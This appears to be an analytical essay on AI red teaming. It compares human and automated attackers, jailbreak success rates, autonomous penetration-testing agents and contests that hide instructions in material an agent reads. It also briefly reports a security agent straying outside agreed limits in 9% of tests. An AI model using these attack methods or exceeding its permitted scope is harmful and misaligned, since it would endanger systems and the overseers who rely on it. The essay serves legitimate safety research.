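Crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms, have few ways to anticipate or avoid harmful ones, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025). Its design sessions involved 15 task creators, 11 workers and three platform representatives, and these groups disagreed about how to communicate the risks. Without an adequate warning, a worker may learn what a task contains only by starting it. Microsoft will face a similar problem as its External Red Team Alliance brings outside specialists into its operations.

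### Does automation protect people?

Bullwinkel and his co-authors recommend automation to cover more risks, not to protect red teamers, but it could do both. With PyRIT, nobody has to invent every abusive prompt or read every reply. Even a ready-made list of prompts may help. One red teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring to be able to think, "I didn't come up with this."

The main objection is that automation leaves people with the worst material. Pendse and colleagues expect red teamers will have to look for content that the automated tools' training data represents poorly, which may be more extreme than what they see now. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar change in crowd work, where people get more of the complex and sensitive tasks as software takes over routine labelling.

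In the earlier invented example, a scorer cut the reading from 1,000 responses to the 67 it had flagged. Someone who read all 67 would see 18 harmful responses instead of 20, so their exposure would hardly fall. Harmful responses would, however, make up 27% of the reading instead of 2%. If the team then ran enough extra tests to fill the time saved, the same person would read about 1,000 flagged responses, about 270 of them harmful.

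The result therefore depends on how the employer uses the time that automation saves. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) treat content moderation as a warning. They argue that social media companies automated it to cut costs and handle more posts, then expected moderators to keep up without more support. Wrongly flagged posts can also add to the workload. AIRT automated to keep up with its workload, so it has a strong reason to use any time saved for more tests.

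Building the tools also exposes people to harmful content. A red teamer told Ren and colleagues that staff label such content to train the automated labellers that are supposed to protect them from it, and called this a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. AIRT also spent months grading examples by hand to check PyRIT's scorers. But a team can reuse a labelled set, so this exposure need not grow with every test.

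Concentration is avoidable if the scorer is good enough for people to check only a sample of its flags. In the invented example, someone who read one flag in ten would see about two harmful responses instead of 20. LLM judges have improved since 2024, so this is more realistic than it was when Gillespie and colleagues dismissed the idea that automation would soon replace such work. They also warned that automation could make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their support, which could happen even if total exposure fell.

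None of these studies measures the net effect of the work on red teamers. AIRT could study it by comparing PyRIT's existing records of who ran which attack with answers to regular, confidential questionnaires. It would need to keep the results from managers, since Gillespie and colleagues caution that monitoring wellbeing can easily turn into workplace surveillance.

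## Can automated attackers replace human ones?

Automation is a poor way to protect red teamers if the software misses what they would have found. In Lesson 5, Bullwinkel and his co-authors say that prioritising risks, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new categories of harm need "human judgment and creativity". They don't claim that people are better than software at getting a model to produce a particular harmful answer, though that is the easiest skill to compare.

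### Breaking a model on request

Crucible is an online platform where people try to trick AI systems into revealing secrets or breaking their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand.

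However, the users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been better or more determined attackers to begin with. The researchers also had to infer who had automated, partly from the number of requests, so a user who gave up after five tries usually counted as a manual failure. Differences in difficulty between challenges probably don't explain the gap, because automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30, though on several of them only one or two people had used it.

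This comparison was between people with scripts and people without them. In more than half of the cases that involved automation, the user also did some of the work by hand. The result is good evidence for Lesson 4, that tools help a red team cover more, but it doesn't show what the tools would achieve without the team. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and use software to try the variations.

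They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops red teaming software, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Two of them co-wrote *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, about the company's agent that builds tests from a plain-language goal. Its first author, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, was one of the 26 people who wrote the *Lessons* paper, and worked at Microsoft at the time.

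In a test on Meta's Llama Scout model, the agent chose the attack methods, wrote the code and ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours. The paper reports a success rate of about 85%, but its breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so full and partial jailbreaks together make up 62% of attacks. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Those findings include 152 of low severity, and the totals add up if the platform also labelled those 152 as refusals.

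Three hours is still very little time for so many attacks. But the authors acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also want a person to decide what to probe, how to interpret the results and how much risk to accept.

Automated attacks can now find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI found some through "intensive automated red-teaming" and used them to improve its safeguards. Its models have also become harder to jailbreak. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

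### The capability gap

If models keep improving and people don't, human attackers should eventually fall behind. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to measure how quickly this might happen. They removed the safety training from 22 models so they would agree to act as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. For each pairing, they took the best result from the attack methods they used, allowing up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

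Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets, so what mattered most was the gap between the two. If *a* is the attacker's exam score, *t* is the target's, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the typical relationship was:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. By this formula, that person would succeed on 64% of requests against a target scoring 80%, 31% against one with the same score as the red teamer, and 11% against one scoring 95%.

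No people took part in the study, so its forecast for human attackers depends on the assumption that an exam score predicts a person's skill at attacking models. A model's exam score doesn't fully predict how well it defends itself. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, probably because of how Meta had trained them. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that people keep learning and can apply a trick that works for one kind of harm to another.

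A red teamer who runs PyRIT with a stronger attacker model gains much of that model's ability, while a team that never upgrades its attacker model will fall behind just as an unaided person would. The capability gap is therefore a strong argument against purely manual testing, which Bullwinkel and his co-authors had already called impractical, but a weaker one against having people direct the tests.

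Panfilov and colleagues note that people discovered several jailbreak strategies, including attacks spread over a conversation, that automated methods did not find on their own but that worked on many models once known. Algorithms with access to a model's inner workings, however, find strange but effective inputs that people often miss. Panfilov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the best attacking models performed about as well as experienced human red teamers.

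### Attacks on whole systems

A model is usually only one component of a product, and Bullwinkel and his co-authors find that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several components. In one operation, red teamers wrote prompts by hand and chained three techniques to extract private data. In another, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, not the AI model.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, make the most direct comparison of people and agents at this kind of work. They had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each entrant's findings by severity and technical difficulty. For their own agent, ARTEMIS, they counted only findings from the first ten hours, to match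 the time the people had.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were valid, and it cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour but came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid. These costs cover only the fees for using the models, not the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them, or the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network. Most of the saving would disappear if an agent needed its own supervisor.

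People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that the professionals had given up on when its page would not load in their browsers. Aside from two common flaws, most vulnerabilities appeared in only one or two people's reports, so replacing ten people with ten copies of one agent might reduce that variety.

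The models in that study are now well out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. This network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

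The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Switching off the safeguards makes the result a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version, but it matters less for red teaming. AIRT already uses models without such safeguards, and a company can test its own network with its defenders' agreement. The head start and the lack of defenders matter more, because real attackers have to get in and avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra also solved none of the challenges rated Elite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, whose tests included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate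 on challenges rated Hard was 39%.

Microsoft is automating this work too. In November 2026, it announced the Web App Pen Test Agent, which looks for vulnerabilities in web applications and tries to exploit them. The agent solved 31.0% of tasks on a benchmark for which the research lab Incalmo had added new flaws to 30 open-source applications. OpenAI's Codex solved 15.2% with the same model, GPT-5.5, so the agent's design made a large difference. Microsoft reports no human result for comparison. Microsoft's agent also passed 91.0% of tests of whether it stayed within agreed limits, compared with 50.0% for a baseline agent. The 9% failure rate is a reason to supervise it on a live system, and a person must approve any fix that Microsoft's software recommends. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab has extended its AI-assisted vulnerability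 research from Windows to the Linux kernel.

These results considerably weaken the claim that attacks on whole systems require human creativity. A similar agent might well have found the outdated video component. But Lin's study, the institute's test and Microsoft's benchmark all targeted ordinary networks and web applications, where it is usually clear whether an attack has worked. The results provide less evidence about operations in which a red teamer has to manipulate an AI model and then exploit the software around it.

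The security company Gray Swan launched a contest on that combination in October 2026. Participants tried to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it would read during a task. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Three of the sponsors are leading AI developers with access to powerful automated attackers, and they still chose to fund human ones.

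The prize money doesn't show that people are better, though. The rules require a person to operate each AI agent under test, so the contest didn't test unattended attackers. Gray Swan also earns part of its income from human red teaming. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, who also co-wrote Lin's study, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the most advanced models because the work has become more technical. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. That talent may matter less against agents, although Fredrikson thinks a student without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

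### Deciding what to test

Bullwinkel and his co-authors advise red teams to start from the damage a failure could cause and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. Both depend on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read an encoding doesn't need testing with prompts written in it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping to write fiction.

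Lin and colleagues found that ARTEMIS was weak at a narrower kind of prioritising. They gave the cheaper version hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one at least once, but rarely when the hints were vague. It could carry out the attacks but often failed to identify where to look. ARTEMIS also tended to report a minor flaw and move on, sometimes missing a more serious one on the same machine.

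Newer models seem much better at this, since the two OpenAI models found routes that the AI Security Institute had not planted. But the institute had already chosen the network and the objective. Finding the best way into a network is a different problem from deciding whether a company should spend its week testing that network, a medical chatbot or an image generator.

Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout shows that people can still make much of the second decision when an agent does the work. The automated scoring gave the maximum score of 1.0 to both a ransomware program and a job advertisement with gendered language. The platform ranked the ransomware as more severe only because its developers had given the two kinds of harm different severity levels. The 68 goals also came from a ready-made list.

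A language model could probably read a product's documentation and draft a sensible list of priorities. None of the comparisons above tested this, so they neither support nor refute the claim that people do it better. An automated system might learn to prioritise whatever is easiest to break. PyRIT's adaptive scenario favours techniques that have worked well before, which helps find more failures but doesn't identify which ones would do the most damage.

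### Harms that nobody has named

Most of these comparisons use some version of attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In Mulla's data, only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked. Under that rule, an attack that works one time in twenty would score about 72% if the tries were independent.

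Researchers can solve this problem by agreeing on a unit and a number of tries. The other problem, that the rate covers only harms somebody has already listed, is harder to solve. Suppose a team tests a companion chatbot for 20 known harms and its software elicits 18 of them, a success rate of 90%. A tester then notices that the chatbot gradually discourages people from seeing their friends. That harm is not on the list, so the rate stays at 90%. If the team adds it and the software elicits it too, the rate rises only to 19 out of 21, or 90.5%, even though the tester's discovery may be the most important result of the exercise.

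Lin's scoring method avoids some of this, because any valid vulnerability earned points even if the researchers had not expected it. That works in computer security, where most people agree that strangers should not have administrator access. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot's effect on friendships, because someone would first have to decide whether the effect is harmful.

Bullwinkel and his co-authors make a similar argument about safety benchmarks, which measure existing ideas of harm. For example, AIRT suspected that a persuasive model could run scams, so the team connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer. This established the risk, but they do not report how many people the scammer would fool. Once people had defined the harm, software could test for it repeatedly, as PyRIT's scam scenario now does.

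This supports the claim that people have been defining new harms, but not the stronger claim that only people can. A model given thousands of user complaints might detect a pattern before any red teamer did. No experiment discussed here compared the new harms that people and models identify, so this claim is the least tested of the three.

### Is red teaming itself the problem?

Some critics doubt the value of red teaming, whether people or software do it. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned that it could become security theatre, reassuring the public without making anything much safer. Organisations used the term "red teaming" for very different exercises and had no common standard for what to test or disclose.

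Bullwinkel and his co-authors acknowledge this scepticism and answer part of it. They offer a common scheme for describing attacks, ask how the field should standardise its methods, and deny that anyone can guarantee an AI system's safety. They aim to make attacks require more resources, through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

They provide much less evidence that the testing leads to fixes. AIRT identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams. Of the five case studies, only the one about the video component describes a fix. The paper doesn't report how many failures the team found across its operations, how many Microsoft fixed, or whether any finding delayed a launch. Those figures would be better evidence against the charge of theatre than a description of the method is.

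Automation could make security theatre more convincing. Dreadnode's platform turns its results into reports for executives and matches each finding to recognised security frameworks. These reports can help a company organise repairs, but a reader may not realise that an 85% success rate includes replies the platform apparently classed as refusals, or that nobody tested for harms outside the list.

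*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the field concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the larger systems around them, including the people who use them. Bullwinkel and his co-authors largely agree on the technical side. They tell red teams to attack complete products, look for ordinary security flaws as well as new ones, and consider users who mean no harm. They address the social side less completely, because AIRT does most of its work before a product ships. At that stage, red teamers can briefly play a distressed user but can't observe how months of use affect real users.
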